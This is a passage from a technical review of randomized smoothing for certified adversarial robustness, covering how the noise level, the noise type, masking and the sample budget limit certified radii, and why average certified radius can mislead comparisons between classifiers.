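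Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, conclude that anyone who wants the best guarantees at a practical number of samples has to use a large σ. The cost is that f must classify much noisier inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier for each of three noise levels and certified 500 images with 100,000 samples each:

| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
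|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Each increase in σ makes larger radii possible but lowers the accuracy at smaller ones. With σ = 1, the classifier has a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3, where the other two have 0%, but it classifies only 44% of the images correctly even without an attack. More samples would do little to raise that 44%, since the images it gets wrong have no useful certificate at any radius.

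Accuracy suffers because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In d dimensions, a Gaussian noise vector has a norm of about σ√d. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 coordinates, the norm is about 388σ, roughly a hundred times the radius limit for 100,000 samples. Doubling σ to double the limit also doubles the norm of the noise.

Mohapatra and colleagues followed the trade-off further on CIFAR-10, training and smoothing with the same σ each time:

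| σ | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correctly classified images | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 21% | 73% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5% | 53% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1% | 41% |

The mean certified radius over all images peaks near σ = 0.5 and falls at higher σ, because the loss in accuracy outweighs the larger radii on the images still classified correctly.

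The sample limit matters more when σ is small. At σ = 0.12, the certified radii of correctly classified images average 2.8σ, not far below the limit for 100,000 samples. At σ = 3, they average only 0.6σ, and 40 samples would be enough to certify a larger radius if they all agreed. The sample limit stops being the main obstacle at large σ only because f's predictions under noise are too inconsistent for the radius to come near it.

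Increasing σ also hurts some classes more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a label occupies a bounded region of the input space, the region where the smoothed classifier predicts that label shrinks as σ grows and eventually vanishes. On CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest accuracy of any class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1, and that accuracy fell from 67% to 22%. A face recognition system with this problem could have large certified radii on average and still fail on particular groups of people.

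Some of the lost accuracy comes from abstentions rather than wrong labels. Súkeník and colleagues found that raising σ from 0.12 to 1 increased abstentions from 3.8% to 29% and wrong labels from 14.8% to 23.8%. With more noise, the votes spread over more labels, and even a clear leader often gets less than half. Estimating the runner-up's probability separately would allow some of these inputs to be certified, but it can't raise the radius limit for unanimous votes.

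Cohen and colleagues proved that if an image has twice the width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. It can therefore use twice the σ, keep the same top-class probability and certify twice the radius. This helps against an attacker whose perturbation has a fixed norm. But a perturbation that changes every pixel by a given amount also has twice the norm at the higher resolution, so the guarantee against it is no stronger.

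### Choosing the noise level for each input

An image that is easy for f to classify could use a large σ and get a high limit on its certified radius, while a difficult one could use a small σ to keep its correct label. However, the theorem assumes that g uses the same noise at x and x + δ. If a system picks σ separately for each input, the attacker's modified image may get a different σ, and the original image's certificate then does not cover it. Súkeník and colleagues found this error in several earlier methods, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a similar warning about noise that depends on the input.

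Súkeník and colleagues showed that when σ varies smoothly from one input to the next, the theorem allows very little variation in high dimensions. If p_A is 0.99993, about the highest value that can be proved with 100,000 votes, the certificate for an ImageNet-sized input can't cover a neighbouring input whose σ is more than 0.7% lower, however close the two inputs are. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 5.5%. These limits are for inputs almost no distance apart, so in practice σ has to vary even less.

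They then built a method that follows these restrictions and gives a slightly larger σ to images that are far from their nearest neighbours in the training data. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, it beat a constant σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by reducing the drop at the end of the curve. It was generally worse at higher noise levels, and numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet.

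*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the restriction by letting σ jump between a few fixed values and proving that it stays constant near the input. First, one smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.5 and 1, and CERTIFY gives a radius within which this choice can't change. Then a second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to label the image, and CERTIFY gives a radius for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage gets half of α, which lowers the limit only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ at n = 10,000.

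Sun and colleagues compared this method on ImageNet with two fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image. All four used 10,000 samples:

| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
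| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, the dual method loses between 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points up to radius 1.5 and gains 17 at radius 2. It does much better than a fixed σ of 1 at small radii, but at radius 2 it does worse than both σ = 1 and Multiscale.

The dual method succeeds partly because its classifier was trained further on the chosen noise levels, unlike the two fixed classifiers. Without this training, it did worse on CIFAR-10 than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius from 0 to 1.5 where both results are available, and worse than a fixed σ of 1 from radius 1.25 onwards.

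The second stage adds about 60% to the computing time, which rose from 14 to 23 seconds per image on CIFAR-10. The extra time is worthwhile because it allows certificates beyond the old limit. Using the same time to draw more samples at σ = 0.5 would raise the limit only from 1.60 to 1.67, and reaching radius 2 that way would take about 22 times as many samples as before.

The largest σ on the list still limits the radius for every image. When Sun and colleagues allowed only σ = 0.25 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 11.6% at radius 1.5 and zero at 1.75. With σ = 0.5 and 0.625, it was 7.4% at radius 1.75 and zero at 2, because σ = 0.625 limits the radius to 1.98. An image assigned σ = 0.25 has a limit of only 0.79, even if all 10,000 votes agree.

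## Do other kinds of noise have the same limit?

The bound α^(1/n) comes from counting votes, so it is the same whatever noise produced the copies. The step from p_A to a radius does depend on the noise, and each kind needs its own theorem. If a theorem certifies a radius r(p) when the top-class probability is p, and r rises with p, then n votes can certify at most

r(α^(1/n)).

For Gaussian noise, r(p) is σΦ⁻¹(p), which gives the radius limit in the previous section. For other noise, the effect of more samples depends on how r behaves near p = 1. If r goes to infinity there, more samples always raise the limit, though perhaps very slowly. If r approaches a finite value, the certified radius can't exceed that value, however many samples are used.

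### Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give radius formulas for more than a dozen families of noise. Many of them protect against perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. For independent Laplace noise, whose density in each coordinate falls off as e^(−|t|/λ), the ℓ1 radius is

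r(p) = −λ ln(2(1 − p)).

For noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ in each coordinate, it is

r(p) = λ(2p − 1).

Gaussian noise has the same radius in the ℓ1 norm as in the ℓ2 norm. The table below gives the limits at α = 0.001. It also converts λ into σ, the standard deviation of the noise in one coordinate, so that noise of equal strength can be compared. For Laplace noise σ is √2λ, and for uniform noise it is λ/√3.

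| Sample budget (n) | Gaussian | Laplace | Laplace, in σ | Uniform | Uniform, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 2.01λ | 1.42σ | 0.867λ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 4.29λ | 3.03σ | 0.986λ | 1.71σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 6.58λ | 4.66σ | 0.9986λ | 1.73σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 8.89λ | 6.28σ | 0.99986λ | 1.73σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 11.19λ | 7.91σ | 0.999986λ | 1.73σ |

With 100 samples, the three limits are almost equal. With 100,000, the Laplace limit is more than three times the uniform one.

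The difference comes from the tails of the noise. Yang and colleagues show that in all three cases, the ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in a single coordinate stays below with probability p. The limit is therefore the value that this noise exceeds with probability 1 − α^(1/n), which is about 7/n when α is 0.001. For Laplace noise, making this probability ten times smaller raises the value by 2.3λ, so every tenfold increase in n adds 2.3λ to the limit, which grows like ln n. Gaussian tails are thinner, so the limit grows only like √(ln n). Uniform noise never exceeds λ, so the limit can't either, however large n is.

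Uniform noise caps the certified radius at λ, even if p_A is exactly 1. The noisy copies of an input fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker changes one pixel by λ, the cube moves by half its width, so half of the new copies fall outside the old cube, where nothing is known about f's answers. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, state that a perturbation of ℓ1 norm r can change the probability of a label by at most r/(2λ), so a fall from 1 to 1/2 takes a perturbation of at least λ. They also developed a related method that needs no sampling, but for an input with unanimous votes, 1,000 samples already give a radius within 2% of the cap.

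### A low limit can go with better results

Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 results, although it looks like the worst choice judged by these limits. They certified classifiers with 100,000 samples at α = 0.001 and picked the best noise level for each radius. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise. At radius 4, it was 25% and 14% on ImageNet, and 18% and 3% on CIFAR-10.

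With this budget, reaching radius 4 requires a σ of at least 2.31 for uniform noise but only 0.64 for Laplace noise. These minimums assume a unanimous vote, and most inputs probably get a less decisive one. For the same σ and p_A, uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise whenever p_A is below about 0.94. At p_A = 0.8, the radius is 1.04σ for uniform noise, 0.84σ for Gaussian noise and 0.65σ for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues also proved that for inputs with p_A barely above 1/2, cube-shaped noise gives the largest ℓ1 radius among comparable distributions.

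More samples may help very little even when a radius formula has no maximum. Another distribution in the same paper has a density proportional to e^(−‖x‖∞/λ), where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Its ℓ1 radius goes to infinity as p approaches 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the paper's method gives a limit of 3,071.9λ with 100,000 samples and 3,074.2λ with a million, so ten times the computation would increase the largest certifiable radius by less than 0.1%.

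### Masking words

Adding a small number to a word makes no sense, so smoothing methods for text often mask words instead. The simplest scheme masks each word independently with probability β, the masking rate, and f labels the remaining text. The radius is the number of words an attacker can replace without changing g's answer.

Suppose the attacker replaces r words. With probability β^r, the mask hides all of them, and f sees exactly what it would have seen if the attacker had done nothing. The votes can differ only when at least one replaced word survives the masking, which has probability 1 − β^r. In the worst case, p_A falls by that full amount. After a unanimous vote, the change is therefore harmless if

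α^(1/n) − (1 − β^r) > 1/2.

*Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule and shows that no better one exists if p_A is all that is known about f. Even if p_A were known to be 1, the rule would require β^r to be more than 1/2. So no number of samples can certify a change to r words unless the mask hides all r of them more than half the time.

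Take a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the ten-word review "The soup was cold and the waiter was very rude". At α = 0.001, the largest number of replaced words that a certificate can cover is:

| Masking rate (β) | Words left, on average | Copies showing neither "cold" nor "rude" | Limit, n = 100 | Limit, n = 1,000 | Limit, any n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
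| 0.6 | 4 | 36% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 49% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 64% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 81% | 5 | 6 | 6 |

At a masking rate of 0.8, certifying one replaced word takes 20 agreeing votes, two words take 46 and three take 573. Four words cannot be certified with any number of votes, because the mask hides all four only 41% of the time. Raising the masking rate to 0.9 makes it possible to certify six words with the same 1,000 samples.

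A higher masking rate leaves f fewer words to use. At a rate of 0.8, almost two thirds of the copies contain neither of the words that make the review negative. The votes can be unanimous only if f also outputs "negative" when little more than "the" and "was" is left, and such a classifier would do badly on positive reviews. Above a rate of about 0.933, the mask hides all ten words in more than half of the copies. The smoothed classifier then gives every ten-word review the same label, so the certificate covers any change and is useless.

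Longer texts keep more unmasked words at the same masking rate. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, an earlier masking method by Zeng and colleagues, on the news dataset AG News. As the masking rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%, while the median number of certified word changes rose from 1 to 5. At rates of 0.4 to 0.7, RanMASK's medians are higher than the rule above allows, because RanMASK enlarges the radius using an additional estimated quantity. Chen and colleagues object that its certificates do not account for the error in that estimate, and that correcting this reduces the result to the plain rule. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to models that rank documents for a search query.

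### Pixels and program files

Images can lose pixels in the same way. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep exactly k randomly chosen pixels and hide the rest. Their certificates cover attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. The chance that all r changed pixels are hidden is now C(d − r, k)/C(d, k), where d is the number of pixels and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, using 10,000 samples and α = 0.05. The limits in the table follow from their formula:

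| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy | Limit (pixels) | Median certified radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 52 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 26 | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 5 | 4 |

Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit, but the median radius eventually falls because f misclassifies too many copies. At k = 45, a radius of 8 pixels requires a lower bound on p_A of about 0.88 and a radius of 9 requires 0.91, so the median image's lower bound is between these values. More samples can't make such a vote unanimous, and the median stayed the same when Levine and Feizi repeated the test with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

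Program files come much closer to their limit. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, smooth a malware detector by deleting bytes at random. Their certificates cover attackers who insert, delete or replace bytes, and the radius formula is the one for masking, with the deletion rate in place of β. Without smoothing, the detector was 98.9% accurate on one of their two datasets. With smoothing, the results were:

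| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Limit for any n (bytes) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 |

At least half of the files were at the limit or within four bytes of it. The detector can work after losing so many bytes because the files are long. Deleting 99% of a 250,000-byte file leaves 2,500 bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, about 9,700 agreeing votes at α = 0.001 would be enough to certify the missing byte. Raising the rate to 99.9% added 551 bytes to the median certified radius but lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points.

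Huang and colleagues also moved the limit by changing the voting rule. If the detector flags a file as malicious even when fewer than half of its copies look malicious, an attacker has to change more votes to hide it. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. By their formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 5%. The radius for harmless files becomes much smaller, at most about 11 bytes, but this matters little if attackers have no reason to make harmless files look dangerous. Extra samples also raise the limit for malicious files more when the threshold is low. At exactly 5%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 agreeing votes raises it from 571 to 597 bytes, compared with a rise from 135 to 138 at a threshold of one half.

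Their proof is not tight, so a better one might allow a larger radius at the same deletion rate.

### Replacing words at random

In theory, the cap on masking disappears if the system replaces words with random ones instead of hiding them. Chen and colleagues point out that this noise can turn any sentence into any other of the same length. If p_A is exactly 1, f must therefore give every sentence of that length the same label, and the radius is infinite, as with Gaussian noise. They also prove that for the same p_A and rate, random replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking, and that its advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

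With a large vocabulary, using this advantage takes very many samples. At a rate of 0.4, masking can't certify even one changed word. Random replacement can, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 words their formula requires about 620,000 agreeing votes at α = 0.001. The attacker's word turns up so rarely among the random replacements that a smaller sample gives almost no information about how f responds to it. If the system instead replaces single characters from an alphabet of 100, about 2,050 agreeing votes are enough to certify one changed character.

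### Which guarantees are short of samples?

More samples substantially raise the limit for Gaussian and Laplace noise, and for random replacement once n is large enough for the vocabulary. They help mainly on inputs with unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. With uniform noise or masking at a threshold of one half, around 1,000 samples usually bring the radius close to its maximum. A larger radius then requires wider noise or more masking, and a base classifier that can still recognise the input despite the change.

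The input's dimension also limits Gaussian certificates when researchers measure a perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any coordinate. They often use this norm because many attacks change every pixel slightly. Changing all d coordinates by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the Gaussian ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is 388 for an ImageNet input. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the ℓ∞ radius is at most about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels, and a million samples raise this limit only to 2.9. Yang and colleagues proved that no other noise can improve on this dependence on d by more than a constant factor if the certificate uses only p_A.

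## How does the sample budget change measured robustness?

Most inputs do not reach the radius limit, because f gives some of their noisy copies a different label. More samples also increase the certified radius for these inputs, by bringing the lower confidence bound closer to p_A. The table compares the radius the theorem gives for a known p_A with the radius CERTIFY returns at α = 0.001 after a typical vote. In a typical vote, the top label gets a share p_A of the copies, rounded to a whole number of votes.

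| p_A | Radius if p_A is known | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.76σ | 1.11σ | 1.26σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.35σ | 1.98σ | 2.29σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.50σ | 2.36σ | 3.00σ |

With 100,000 samples, each certified radius is within 3% of the full one. With 100 samples, it is only 49% to 59% of it.

Inputs with a narrow majority can lose their certificate altogether. To return a radius, CERTIFY needs at least 66 votes out of 100, 550 out of 1,000 or about 50,490 out of 100,000. An input with p_A = 0.6 has a radius of 0.25σ, but with 100 samples CERTIFY usually abstains on it.

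Finding the label takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. When Cohen and colleagues ran their prediction algorithm on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it returned the correct label for 65% of images with 100 samples, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000, and abstained on 12%, 4% and 1% respectively. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that the smoothed classifier misclassifies.

### Split votes and unanimous votes

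When the votes are split, the gap between p_A and its lower bound is roughly

z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.001 it is 3.09. This formula comes from approximating the binomial distribution by a normal one. The gap shrinks like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many samples make it ten times smaller. For p_A = 0.9, going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples cuts the loss in radius from 0.17σ to 0.017σ.

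When all n noise samples vote for the same class, the gap between 1 and the lower bound on that class's probability is about ln(1/α)/n, so using a hundred times as many samples makes the gap about a hundred times smaller.

The two formulas are equal when the expected number of copies that f gives another label, n(1 − p_A), is about 5. The first formula is a good guide when this number is typically much larger than 5, and the second is better when it is smaller. The same input can move from one case to the other as n grows. For p_A = 0.999, f usually gives every copy the same label when n = 100, but gives about 100 copies another label when n = 100,000.

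### A formula for the average radius

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derived a simple formula for the effect of n on a whole test set. They began with the normal approximation above and replaced Φ⁻¹(p) with 5.063(p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135), which is close to it and easier to handle. Keeping only the largest term in 1/√n, they found that the certified radius is the full radius multiplied by

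1 − 0.135 · h(p_A) · z_α/√n,

where h depends only on p_A. They took h to be about 12.14 for every p_A above 0.8, which gives

1 − 1.64 · z_α/√n.

If this factor is the same for every input, it also applies to the average radius, for any distribution of p_A between 0.8 and 1. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant is 2 instead of 1.64. The noise level cancels out in both cases.

To test the formula, Seferis and colleagues took the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and certified 500 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different sample budgets. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.385 with 10,000 samples, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. The table sets their measurements beside the formula and the radius limit, each as a share of its value at n = 10,000:

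| Sample budget (n) | Average radius | Measured share | Share by the formula | Share by the radius limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.385 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.319 | 83% | 88% | 77% |
| 500 | 0.292 | 76% | 81% | 69% |
| 250 | 0.258 | 67% | 72% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.203 | 53% | 52% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.152 | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 25 | 0.090 | 23% | below zero | 22% |

As the number of samples decreases, the average certified radius falls more slowly than the radius limit, because images with split votes were already below the limit. From 10,000 samples down to 250, the average falls faster than the formula predicts. The formula is almost exact at 100 samples, but below that its prediction falls too fast and is negative at 25, where the normal approximation is no longer reasonable.

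### Where the formula fails

The formula underestimates the loss at larger budgets because of inputs with p_A close to 1. By the paper's expression, h stays between about 10 and 13 for p_A from 0.8 to 0.99, but rises to 21 at 0.999 and about 40 at 0.9999. The constant 1.64 therefore doesn't hold for the inputs with the largest radii.

The normal approximation fails there as well. For p_A = 0.999 and 1,000 samples, it gives a radius of 2.64σ, while the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 2.36σ after a typical vote. After a unanimous vote, the estimated variance is zero, so the approximation's lower bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. Seferis and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound for the certificates themselves, so those remain valid.

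For an input with p_A = 0.999999, the formula predicts that 100,000 samples will certify 98% of the full radius. The vote is usually unanimous, so the samples actually certify only 80%. More samples would still help this input considerably, although the formula predicts almost no further gain.

The measured reduction in radius also depends on σ more than the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 19% at σ = 0.12, 17% at σ = 0.25, 14% at σ = 0.5 and 13% at σ = 1. One would expect this if less noise leads to more unanimous votes.

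The ImageNet results fit the formula less well, and one column seems to be mislabeled. The average radii listed for 10,000 samples are 0.477, 0.734 and 0.875 at the three noise levels. Sun and colleagues' paper on average certified radius reports nearly the same averages with 100,000 samples (0.476, 0.733 and 0.875) for ImageNet classifiers trained in the same way, so the column probably shows results for 100,000. If so, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 30% at σ = 0.25 and 24% at σ = 1, while the formula predicts 15%.

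Seferis and colleagues say in summary that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples reduces the radius by about 20%. That is roughly right for a cut from 10,000 to 1,000 samples on CIFAR-10, but a further cut to 100 leaves only about half the radius. They also suggest testing a classifier with as few as 100 samples and extrapolating to larger budgets, which may give a useful estimate of the radius but doesn't certify it.

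### Certified accuracy at other budgets

Cohen and colleagues projected how certified accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 would change with more or fewer samples, assuming that each label would keep the same share of the votes. This assumption is reasonable for split votes but optimistic when projecting a unanimous vote to a larger budget. For example, an input with p_A = 0.999999 usually gets a unanimous vote from 100,000 samples. The projection would assume another unanimous vote from 10 million samples and give a radius of 4.83σ. With that many samples, about ten votes would actually go to other labels, and the radius would be about 4.57σ.

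Seferis and colleagues showed that if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, using n samples lowers certified accuracy at any radius by at most z_α/√n. At α = 0.001, this limit is 1 percentage point for 100,000 samples, 10 points for 1,000 and 31 points for 100. The measured losses, averaged over all radii, stayed below these values.

At a single radius, the loss can be much larger than the formula allows, because real values of p_A cluster near 1. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5. With 1,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.23, so certified accuracy at 1.5 falls to zero. This is a loss of 29 points, compared with the 10 allowed by the formula.

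### How the budget can reverse a ranking

Researchers often compare classifiers by average certified radius. Sun and colleagues argue against this, partly because the ranking can depend on the sample budget.

Their example is a test set with two equally common labels, smoothed with σ = 1. One classifier gives every input the same label. It is wrong on half the test set, but its votes are always unanimous, so its average certified radius is half the radius limit. The other classifier has p_A = 0.9 on every input and is right on all of them. The first three rows below are from Sun and colleagues, and the last two follow from the same formulas:

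| Sample budget (n) | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | Constant |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | p_A = 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | Constant |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.11 | Constant |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 | Constant |

These values assume that the second classifier gets exactly 90% of the votes each time. The differences in the first three rows are so small that ordinary variation in the votes could move the points where the ranking changes. The constant classifier's large advantage at ordinary budgets doesn't depend on the 90% assumption. With more samples, the second classifier's average approaches 1.28, while the constant classifier's average grows without limit.

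Sun and colleagues prove that this happens in every classification problem. With K labels, a classifier that always returns the most common label is right on at least 1/K of the test set, so its average certified radius is at least 1/K of the radius limit. With enough samples, this lower bound exceeds any chosen value.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common labels, a constant classifier with σ = 1 gets an average certified radius of 0.38 from 100,000 samples. Sun and colleagues measured 0.534 for an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images, and the constant classifier would need about 150 million samples to match that. Increasing σ raises the average without more samples. At σ = 3, the constant classifier gets 1.14 from 100,000 samples, more than any trained CIFAR-10 classifier in their paper. Comparing classifiers at the same σ prevents this, but the average still depends on n.

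### Gains on easy inputs and losses on hard ones

Training can similarly raise a classifier's average certified radius by improving its performance on inputs it already classifies well. With 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because an input with p_A below 1/2 has no certificate.

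Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from four major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported average certified radius, and seven based their claim on it without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

They then compared several training methods with Gaussian training, which simply adds noise to the training images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 samples:

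| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

SmoothAdv trains on adversarially perturbed noisy images, and CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently. Both produce more inputs with p_A near 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more with p_A near 0. CAT-RS raises the average certified radius by 35% but lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 6.4 percentage points.

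The last row comes from a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the metric. Partway through training, it discards the images with low p_A, which make up a fifth of the training set at σ = 0.5. It then reweights the data to show the model the easiest remaining images more often, and searches for noise that still makes the model fail on them. The method gave the highest average on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's improvement over Gaussian training.

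This experiment is stronger evidence than the constant classifier example because it shows that a method designed to ignore the hardest training images can reach the best published average. It doesn't show that the earlier improvements were worthless, since at radius 1 the best methods certify about 15 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images than Gaussian training does. Sun and colleagues themselves write that the field has made progress.

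### Is the average still useful?

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. It therefore gives equal weight to every unit of radius, and easy inputs count for more only because the theorem certifies much larger radii for them. Someone who expects all attack sizes up to some maximum to be equally likely could reasonably use this area to choose a classifier.

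Few users value every increase in certified radius equally. If an application needs protection only up to radius 0.5, a larger radius has no value, and a classifier with a lower average certified radius may protect more inputs at 0.5. The area under the certified accuracy curve also leaves out any robustness beyond the largest radius the sample budget can certify, so it depends on the budget even for the same classifier.

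For comparisons at a fixed n and α, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the best noise level separately for each radius and reporting the certified accuracy there. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, had already objected to comparing a single classifier with the resulting curve, because each σ gives a different smoothed classifier and no one classifier achieves all the values on the curve. This objection matters if one system has to do well at several radii, but not if a user has already chosen a radius and only needs the best classifier for it.

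Jeong and Shin reported the average certified radius, but they did not choose the classifier with the highest average for their main CIFAR-10 results. They chose a version with an average of 0.645 and an accuracy of 79.6% without an attack over one with 0.666 and 77.6%. The average does little harm when it is used like this, beside certified accuracy at several radii, but it becomes a problem when it is the only basis for a ranking.

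### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When sample budgets differ, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from about 100,000 samples per input. Readers can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for a smaller budget without running the model again.

Suppose someone wants to certify radius 0.5 at σ = 1 on a small device, with 100 samples and α = 0.01. The lower bound on p_A must be at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69, which requires a p_A of about 0.81. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Sun and colleagues, p_A is at least 0.81 on 31.6% of the test images, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. The result would vary slightly between runs because of the noise.

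The distribution of p_A also allows a stricter comparison. If one classifier has at least as many correctly classified inputs as the other above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is at least as good at every radius and sample budget. Often neither classifier meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, the method of Sun and colleagues has the highest average of the seven they compared but is the worst for p_A below 0.75.

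The conversion works best from a large budget to a smaller one, because inputs with unanimous votes look the same in the measured distribution, even if a larger budget would give them different radii.

### How to read a table of published results

Results in the same table can come from different sample budgets. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. They used 100,000 samples per image to certify CIFAR-10 but only 10,000 for ImageNet, and compared their results with numbers copied from earlier papers. One of those papers, by Cohen and colleagues, used 100,000 samples per image on both datasets. The comparison tables don't list the budgets.

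Increasing the budget from 10,000 to 100,000 samples matters little at small multiples of σ and a great deal near 3.20σ, the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. An input that just reaches 1σ with 10,000 samples would typically reach 1.03σ with 100,000. Similarly, 2σ would become 2.06σ, and 3σ would become about 3.3σ.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method in their table. This radius is 2σ if they used σ = 0.25. More samples would raise their result slightly, so the sample budget does not explain their lead.

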